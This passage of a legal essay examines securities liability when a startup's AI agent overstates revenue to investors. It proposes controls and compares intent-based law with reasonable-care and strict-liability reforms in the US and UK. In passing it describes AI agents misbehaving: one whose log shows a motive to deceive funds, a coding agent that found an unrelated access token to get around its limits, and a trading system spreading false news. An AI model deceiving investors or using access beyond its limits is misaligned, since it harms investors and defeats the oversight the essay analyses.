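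### Five controls for the startup

The startup could meet most of these expectations with five controls. The table shows which duty each control would help meet, both for the startup and for a listed company or broker that used a similar agent.

| Control | Duty it serves for the startup | Duty it serves for a listed company or broker |
|---|---|---|
| Approved facts linked to the accounts | Reasonable care under state securities acts | Disclosure controls; Rule 2210's ban on misleading claims |
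| Limits on the agent's authority | Keeping the exemption from registration | Regulation FD; Rule 3110 |
| Human approval of material figures | Reasonable care; good faith under section 20(a) | Disclosure controls; approval under Rule 2210 |
| Logs | Proving that it took care | Evaluating controls; keeping required records |
| Correcting everyone misinformed | The duty to correct | Regulation FD, if the correction is itself important news; the duty to correct |

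The startup keeps a short list of figures that its AI agent may give, each with a definition, a date and a link to the accounts. The entry for revenue might be "ARR $6.0 million, subscriptions only, March 31". The model writes the sentence but leaves a blank for the number, which ordinary software fills in from the list. This is safer than letting the model look up and write the figure itself, because the agents in the vending simulations often misstated payments soon after reading the ledger. Another program blocks any message that contains a revenue figure not on the list.

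That would have stopped the $9.0 million figure, unless somebody had put it on the list. A wrong entry is worse than a single wrong answer because the agent will repeat it to every investor. The software may also miss claims that contain no listed figure, such as "we have doubled since last spring". It cannot detect when an answer gives an accurate number but leaves out something important.

**Limits on authority.** The startup decides which investors the agent may contact and which subjects it must leave to a person, such as valuation, forecasts and other investors' offers. A fixed contact list helps preserve the Rule 506(b) exemption. The startup should enforce these limits by restricting the agent's access to systems, because written prohibitions reduce a model's misconduct but don't eliminate it.

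Limits on an agent can fail in two ways. The agent may find a way around them that nobody blocked, as the coding agent at PocketOS did when it found an access token in an unrelated file. The agent may also exceed a limit that investors didn't know about, and the startup is probably still responsible for what the agent told them.

Someone who knows the accounts approves each message that contains a material figure before the agent sends it. If the agent drafts 400 answers a week and 60 contain such a figure, checking those 60 at three minutes each takes three hours, while checking all 400 would take 20. The reviewer needs to see the relevant line of the accounts beside the draft, or they can judge only whether the figure sounds plausible.

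The most likely failure is that the reviewer stops reading the drafts. After several weeks of correct drafts, a busy founder may approve all 60 in four minutes, or four seconds each. The log would record those times, and investors would use them to argue that the review was a formality. An unread approval could be worse for the founder than no approval, because the founder would have personally authorized a false figure without any basis for it. A court could treat that as reckless if the founder knew the agent sometimes got revenue wrong.

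The startup can test its reviewers by planting false figures among the drafts. If a reviewer approves 8 of 20 planted errors, the reviewer misses about 40 percent of errors like those, and the startup needs to give each reviewer fewer drafts or use a different reviewer. A company with no employees, like Polsia, may have to pay an outside accountant to do this work.

Approving an agent's work without reading it also makes any claim that the work was reviewed false. Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026) warns that a company can mislead investors by promoting what its agents do while playing down their risks, including over-reliance. If the startup told the funds that a person checked every figure, that would be a representation too, and the founder would know whether it was true.

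The startup logs every message, the data behind it, the version of the model and its instructions, and who approved it and when. A careful startup uses this log to prove that it took care, so deleting it early or keeping only summaries would defeat its purpose. The log can miss conversations if the agent uses a channel that nobody connected to the log.

A log is of limited use if people only sample it. Suppose the agent has given 1,000 answers, ten of them false, and the founder reads 50 at random. The founder has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. Searching all 1,000 for revenue figures and comparing each with the approved list would be quicker and would find every plain misstatement of revenue. Reading the log carries a legal risk, however, because a founder who finds a false figure can no longer rely on ignorance if the agent repeats it.

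**Correction.** The founder should stop the agent as soon as they find the $9.0 million figure, so that it does not repeat the error. The startup should then use the log to find everyone who received the figure and send each of them the right one, with an explanation of the difference and time to reconsider the price. It should also ask them to pass the correction to anyone they forwarded the agent's memo to. Adding a document with the right number to the data room is not enough, because a fund that has already done its analysis may never open it.

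A clear correction before closing is the most valuable of the five controls. A fund that knows the true figure when it buys generally cannot sue over the false one under a state securities act, and it would struggle to show that it relied on the false figure. The correction fails if it reaches only some of the funds, or only a junior analyst who doesn't pass it on. The startup may also lose the round by making the correction, so a founder might be tempted to delay it.

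After closing, the startup can only offer compensation. The Uniform Securities Act lets a seller formally offer to buy the shares back at the original price plus interest. A buyer who does not accept within 30 days normally loses the right to sue under section 509. The seller must be able to pay everyone who accepts, so the startup should make the offer before it spends much of the $20 million.

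## Does law built on intent fail for AI agents, and what would replace it?

Law built on intent fails for AI agents in some situations, but fewer than its critics suggest. When a company sells its own shares, claims that don't require intent cover many of the cases that intent-based law misses. The gap is widest when a company's AI agent misleads a whole market and investors then buy shares from one another. The most promising replacement would make the company liable unless it proved it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the falsehood. A 2023 US Senate bill proposed such a rule but never became law.

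### What exactly is the complaint?

Critics complain that a careful company can keep the gains from a falsehood because no person intended it. In case C, the funds overpaid by about $6.7 million but have no claim under Rule 10b-5 because nobody at the startup had scienter.

If a human employee had honestly miscalculated ARR, the startup would not have committed fraud either. Using an AI agent does change the result in case D, because the startup would probably have been liable for fraud if a human fundraiser had written the line about closing the round.

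Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, attributes the failure of intent-based law to the opacity of AI systems. In one example, a trading system whose only goal is profit has access to share prices, news and a Twitter account. It learns to repost news stories, including false ones, around the time of its trades, and makes money when a stock crashes. Its designer can truthfully say that nobody told it to spread falsehoods. If the legal test is whether the designer intended the effect on the price, Bathaee writes, "there will almost never be any liability".

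Bathaee finds a similar problem with statements of opinion. Suppose a bank uses AI to value the homes behind the mortgage securities it sells. Under *Omnicare*, the bank can argue that it sincerely believed the valuations, and investors may be unable to show that the model gave too little weight to a factor such as the size of the homes.

Opacity seems to explain less about why intent-based law fails for AI agents than Bathaee suggests. Investigators can now read an agent's log and run the agent again, and in case D the log even contains a motive. The funds still lose because they need a guilty person, and making the agent perfectly transparent would not provide one.

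Hall's version of the complaint is closer to the startup's situation. In an article on the "vanishing defendant", Hall says securities law "depends on pinpointing who decided what, and why". In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks whether anything can replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Choudhuri's *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* also concludes that a regime built on tracing scienter to identifiable people is poorly suited to AI. Rauterberg's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in the law on manipulation.

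The funds still know whom to sue, but they can't prove that the defendant had a guilty mind. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through people whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan warns that an AI agent may have no such person behind it. That could be true of an agent that someone releases anonymously, but the startup has a founder, a bank account and $20 million of the funds' money.

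### Are existing duties enough?

Others think existing law can work if courts treat whatever an AI agent says as the company's own statement. Bauer and Langenbucher take roughly this view of EU law, and Atkins has said that firms must answer for their tools. In Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, the lawyers Peterson and Nolette report that US enforcement agencies have also expressed confidence in their existing powers, but doubt that this confidence is justified for crimes.

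This view is mostly right about the funds. They bought directly from the startup, so they may be able to recover under a state securities act or a warranty without proving fraud.

It works much less well for people who buy on a stock exchange. Suppose a listed company's AI agent overstates revenue to analysts, and the share price rises from $20 to $23. Before the company corrects the figure, investors buy 2 million shares from other investors, overpaying by $6 million in total. The company didn't sell these shares, so the buyers generally can't use the laws that let a buyer sue the seller. A negligence claim would probably fail too, because the company made no statement to most of them. That leaves Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove scienter.

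The SEC could still pursue the company for weak disclosure controls and might give the buyers any penalty it collected. But the buyers would depend on the SEC to bring the case, and a penalty might cover only a small part of their loss.

### Does an intent rule reward companies for not looking?

An intent rule can make supervision unprofitable. Suppose the startup could pay a person $20,000 to review its agent's messages, and review would cut the chance that a false figure leads the funds to overpay by $6.7 million from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the funds could recover only by proving intent, and nobody had intended to mislead them, the startup would expect to gain $670,000 from such errors without review but only $67,000 with it. Review would therefore cost the startup about $600,000 in expected gains, plus the $20,000 fee.

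An agent might also understate revenue, which would cost the startup money. But a founder has more reason to look for a mistake when the price comes in too low than when it comes in too high, so over time a company could end up correcting only the errors that hurt it.

Existing law covers a founder who deliberately avoids learning the truth. Under the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case that Bathaee cites, a founder would be willfully blind if they believed that the agent was very probably inflating revenue and switched off its log to avoid finding out. The founder in case B may not have done anything so deliberate, but ignoring specific warnings can be reckless.

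Neither doctrine clearly covers a founder who never tests the agent and never receives a warning. This founder has no suspicion to avoid confirming. A court could call the conduct reckless if the danger was obvious. That finding will become easier as more people learn how often agents make false statements and more companies check for them. For now, the founder could argue that failing to test was merely negligent, as Ernst & Ernst's failure to uncover the mail rule allegedly was in *Hochfelder*.

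An intent rule also makes testing legally risky. A founder who tests the agent and finds that one answer in ten is wrong has created evidence of what they knew, which they could have avoided by not testing. A rule based on reasonable care encourages testing, because test results help a company defend itself and their absence makes it look careless.

The problem also arises when founders don't plan their ignorance. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) cites behavioral research suggesting that delegating a task to AI makes dishonesty feel less serious, particularly when people specify only the result they want. An employee who would never write a false revenue figure may find it easy to ask for "a positive investor update" and approve what comes back. The firm adds that prosecutors can use such a prompt as evidence if the company keeps it.

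The incentive argument is weakest in case C. The founder tested and supervised the agent, which is what the law should encourage, and making the founder liable for fraud anyway would remove a reason to be careful. Fairness is a better argument for compensating the funds, because the startup has $6.7 million that it would not have received if its agent had told the truth.

### Does strict liability punish honest mistakes?

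Strict liability would make the company pay no matter how careful it had been. Bathaee objects that it works only if people can foresee harm well enough to prevent it or insure against it. He adds that it would favor large companies, which can survive an unexpected judgment better than startups can. Choudhuri warns that blanket liability for conduct that deployers could not have foreseen would discourage useful AI.

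The objection about foresight is not entirely convincing, because a company can take precautions without predicting which answer will be false. It can measure how often its agent makes mistakes, stop the agent from answering questions about revenue, or contact fewer investors. Insurers also set prices based on how often accidents happen, without knowing which customer will have one. Rare, very large losses are still a problem, because the company and its insurer may not have enough data to estimate them.

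How harsh strict liability would be depends mainly on what the company has to pay. If the startup only had to return the $6.7 million overpayment, it would hardly be punished, because it should never have received that money. It would also have some reason to review its agent's messages. If each dispute cost $500,000 in legal fees, review would save an average of $45,000, more than twice what it cost. But if only half of the overpaying investors discovered the error and sued, the startup would still expect to gain about $280,000 by skipping review. So even strict liability may need penalties for companies that fail to check.

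The listed company in the example received none of the $6 million that buyers overpaid. If it had to compensate them, its current shareholders would pay, including some of those same buyers. The sellers who benefited from the high price would keep their gains. A company could owe far more than it earned from the agent, so it might reasonably stop answering investors' questions.

Strict liability therefore suits sales by the company itself much better than trading between investors. US law already makes a similar distinction. A company that misstates a fact in a registration statement is liable without fault, while buyers on the open market normally have to prove scienter. A new rule for AI agents could keep that distinction and still require less than intent for open-market claims.

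### How would the replacements decide the four cases?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that requiring a guilty mind mainly protects human liberty and keeps people from being too afraid to act or speak. For example, US law makes it hard for public figures to win libel suits so that people will speak freely about them. Software has no liberty to protect and can't fear a lawsuit.

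They conclude that where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, it should require reasonable care from the people and companies that design, maintain and use an AI program. Under that rule, the agent's motive would not matter. The startup would be liable in cases A and B, and in cases C and D only if it had been careless.

But Ayres and Balkin also suggest a legal presumption that an AI program intended whatever results a reasonable person would have foreseen. A reasonable person would foresee that investors who are told ARR is $9.0 million will believe it. If a court attributed that presumed intent to the startup, the startup would be liable for fraud in all four cases, however careful its founder had been. The reasonable-care rule is easier to justify because it doesn't treat an innocent mistake as a lie.

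Their argument about liberty also has a gap. The software can't be afraid of liability, but the company that pays for its mistakes can, and it may respond by telling investors less. This is a reason to limit damages or let companies defend themselves by proving care, rather than a reason to require intent. (Courts could not easily adopt the proposal for Rule 10b-5 by themselves, because the Supreme Court based the scienter requirement on the wording of section 10(b).)

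Ayres and Balkin also propose that people should generally not owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. Treating the agent as an employee would apply this principle most directly. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists proposed factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper treats this question separately from whether the system is a legal person. A court could therefore attribute the agent's apparent intent to the startup without giving the agent any rights.

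This approach would probably make the startup liable in case D, just as if a human fundraiser had written the line. In case C, the funds would need other evidence, such as repeated tests showing that the agent inflated revenue when that helped it close a round. Without it, a court would treat the false figure as an honest mistake. This approach is the closest to how the law treats people, but it would make lawsuits depend on expert disputes about what the software was trying to do.

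Bathaee would hold companies liable for an AI agent as if it were an employee only in the most dangerous settings, such as a medical procedure or a closely connected market. Elsewhere, a company that let its AI act autonomously would be liable if it was negligent in testing, limiting or monitoring the AI. Deploying an opaque system could itself be evidence of negligence. If the system also ran unsupervised, the company could be liable for harm it neither intended nor foresaw. Bathaee rejects strict liability as a general rule but comes close to it for the riskiest systems. The founder's supervision would probably protect the startup in cases C and D.

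Choudhuri's sliding scale would set the standard of liability according to what the AI is for, how predictable its harms are, how much it does by itself and how closely people supervise it. Strict liability would apply when companies, underwriters or experts use autonomous AI to prepare the registration statement for an initial public offering without meaningful safeguards. This would matter mainly to underwriters and experts, because section 11 already makes the company liable without fault. Investors would still have to prove scienter if AI merely helped people draft routine disclosures from verified historical data.

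The startup falls between Choudhuri's two examples. Its investors relied heavily on the agent, as buyers in a public offering rely on a registration statement, and the agent wrote to them on its own. But the founder tested and supervised it. The examples don't settle which standard would apply, so neither the startup nor the funds could predict the result in case C. That is a serious weakness in a rule meant to show companies how much supervision they need.

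The *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (FAIRR), a bill that U.S. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in December 2023, would have treated anyone who deployed an AI model as meeting any state-of-mind or negligence requirement in federal securities law for whatever the model did. Under Section 7, a deployer could have avoided this by showing that it "took reasonable steps" to prevent the conduct and its outcome, for instance by adopting and enforcing written policies.

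Under the bill, the startup would have been liable in cases A and B. In cases C and D, the result would have depended on whether the founder's precautions were reasonable. The state securities acts already produce similar results, so the bill would have changed little for the funds. It would have mattered much more to the listed company's investors, who currently have to prove scienter.

A company that could prove it took reasonable steps would not have been liable under the bill, although Choudhuri describes it as strict liability. One problem with the bill's wording was that it covered anyone who "directly or indirectly" deployed a model or caused someone else to, which might have included a vendor or developer that knew nothing about the startup. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the bill for making AI providers responsible for their users' violations. That criticism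 applies more strongly to a distant developer than to the company that chose the agent, gave it a goal and collected the money.

The bill also applied to every state-of-mind requirement in the securities laws. Read literally, it could cover the willfulness prosecutors must prove, so a careless company might have faced criminal punishment as if it had lied on purpose. A better version would cover only civil claims. It could also limit damages when the company sold no shares, so that one mistaken answer to an analyst wouldn't bankrupt the company.

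The table shows whether the startup would be liable for fraud under Rule 10b-5 if courts or Congress adopted each approach.

| Approach | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Yes | Yes, if the warnings were specific | No | Almost certainly not |
| Ayres and Balkin's reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Only if careless | Only if careless |
| Ayres and Balkin's presumed intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
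| AI agent as employee | Yes | Probably | Only if tests reveal a motive | Probably |
| Bathaee's scale | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Choudhuri's scale | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| FAIRR bill of 2023 | Yes | Yes | Not if it proves reasonable steps | Not if it proves reasonable steps |
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers could also try to prevent the falsehood itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. An agent that reliably did so would refuse to send the figure in case D, because it would recognize that it was about to deceive the funds. It could still make the mistake in case C, because it would believe the false number. Using a law-following agent might therefore count as one reasonable step, but it wouldn't replace checking the figures.

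### What has Congress proposed since?

In the last article of a series on AI agents and securities law, Hall wants Congress to legislate soon, in contrast to the trial-and-error enforcement that US regulators tried with crypto. He expects the important questions to become which system produced an outcome and "who is responsible for putting that system into the market". The responsible party would be the startup in all four cases, and perhaps the vendor as well. To decide case C, Congress would also have to say whether the startup's care was a defense.

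Warner and Kennedy reintroduced their *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in August 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act* summarizes the bill as giving the SEC 180 days to write rules on how securities issuers, brokers and others govern their AI. The rules would cover testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits on what the AI may do. The summary does not mention the 2023 rule on state of mind, but it describes a provision that using AI does not let firms break or avoid securities law.

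That provision alone would not help the funds in case C, because the startup there isn't using its agent as an excuse. The funds have failed to prove an element of fraud. California's AB 316 has the same limit. The new SEC rules could matter more. If they covered private companies, the SEC could act against a startup that had not tested its agent, without proving that anyone meant to deceive investors. But the listed company's buyers would still have to prove scienter unless the rules also changed what private investors must prove.

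Warner's other bills deal with different problems. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. According to PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda*, the act would require consumers' AI agents to protect their users' interests. That duty would not help an investor who receives a false figure from a company's agent, because the investor is not the agent's user. In November, Warner, Kennedy and two other senators proposed the AUDIT AI Act, which IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) describes as a bill on disclosing AI investments and how companies finance them. Investors would learn more about spending on data centers, but the IANS article mentions no new liability for what agents say.

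### What can US law learn from the UK?

One UK law could widen the gap and another could help narrow it. Schedule 10A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets investors sue a listed company over misleading information it published to the market. The company is liable for a false statement only if a person with managerial responsibility, normally a director, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. It is liable for an omission only if such a person knew the omission was a dishonest concealment. Investors must also have reasonably relied on the information.

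Schedule 10A is narrower than US law about whose knowledge counts as the company's. Suppose a sales manager puts a false revenue figure into the document store of a listed company's AI agent, and the agent copies it into a stock exchange announcement. Even under the Fifth Circuit's narrow test, the manager's knowledge could count as the company's. In the UK, the company would be liable only if a director also knew the figure was false or was reckless about it. If the agent invented the figure and the directors honestly believed it, investors would have no claim against the company under Schedule 10A. The schedule also rules out most other claims over the same announcement, including ordinary negligence.

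But it doesn't cover everything an agent says. An answer in a private chat is not an announcement to the market, and the startup's shares aren't traded on a market. If the startup sold its shares under English law, the funds could use the Misrepresentation Act, which puts the burden of proof on the startup. English law is thus fairly hard on a company that sells its own shares but lenient toward one that misinforms people trading with each other. Paul Davies, whose 2007 review for the UK Treasury shaped this lenient rule, rejected liability for negligence partly because companies might respond by disclosing less.

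The other law, which took effect on September 1, 2025, makes failure to prevent fraud a criminal offense. Clifford Chance's *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (2026) explains that it applies to large organizations. According to WilmerHale, an organization must meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The startup, with $6.0 million of ARR, would almost certainly be too small.

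According to the UK government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud*, an organization can be guilty if an employee, agent or other "associated person" commits a fraud intending to benefit the organization. Prosecutors don't have to prove that senior managers knew. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. WilmerHale argues that these procedures should address AI specifically, for example by requiring a person to check AI-written statements against their sources before the organization publishes them.

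WilmerHale illustrates the offense with a listed company whose AI drafts an announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows that nobody has signed the contract but approves the announcement to lift the share price, expecting to blame the software if anyone complains. The director may have committed fraud, and the company may have failed to prevent it. The AI introduced the error, but that would be largely irrelevant.

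If the startup were large enough to be covered, case A could lead to a conviction in much the same way. A conviction in case B would be harder to get. Fraud by false representation covers a person who knows a statement "might be" untrue, which could describe a founder who had ignored warnings. WilmerHale suggests it might also cover an employee who knows AI's limitations and approves its work without checking. But prosecutors must prove dishonesty beyond a reasonable doubt, and a busy employee who trusted software that was usually right may have been careless rather than dishonest.

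Cases C and D would not lead to a conviction, because no person committed the underlying fraud. An AI agent is not a person, so it can't be an associated person. The company would not need to show that it had reasonable procedures.

US lawmakers could adopt the defense without requiring that a person be guilty. The resulting rule would closely resemble the FAIRR bill of 2023, in which the company has to prove that it took reasonable steps. Such a rule would be severe as a criminal law because it could convict a company when nobody had acted dishonestly. It is easier to justify as a civil rule, particularly when the company has sold its own shares and still has the proceeds.
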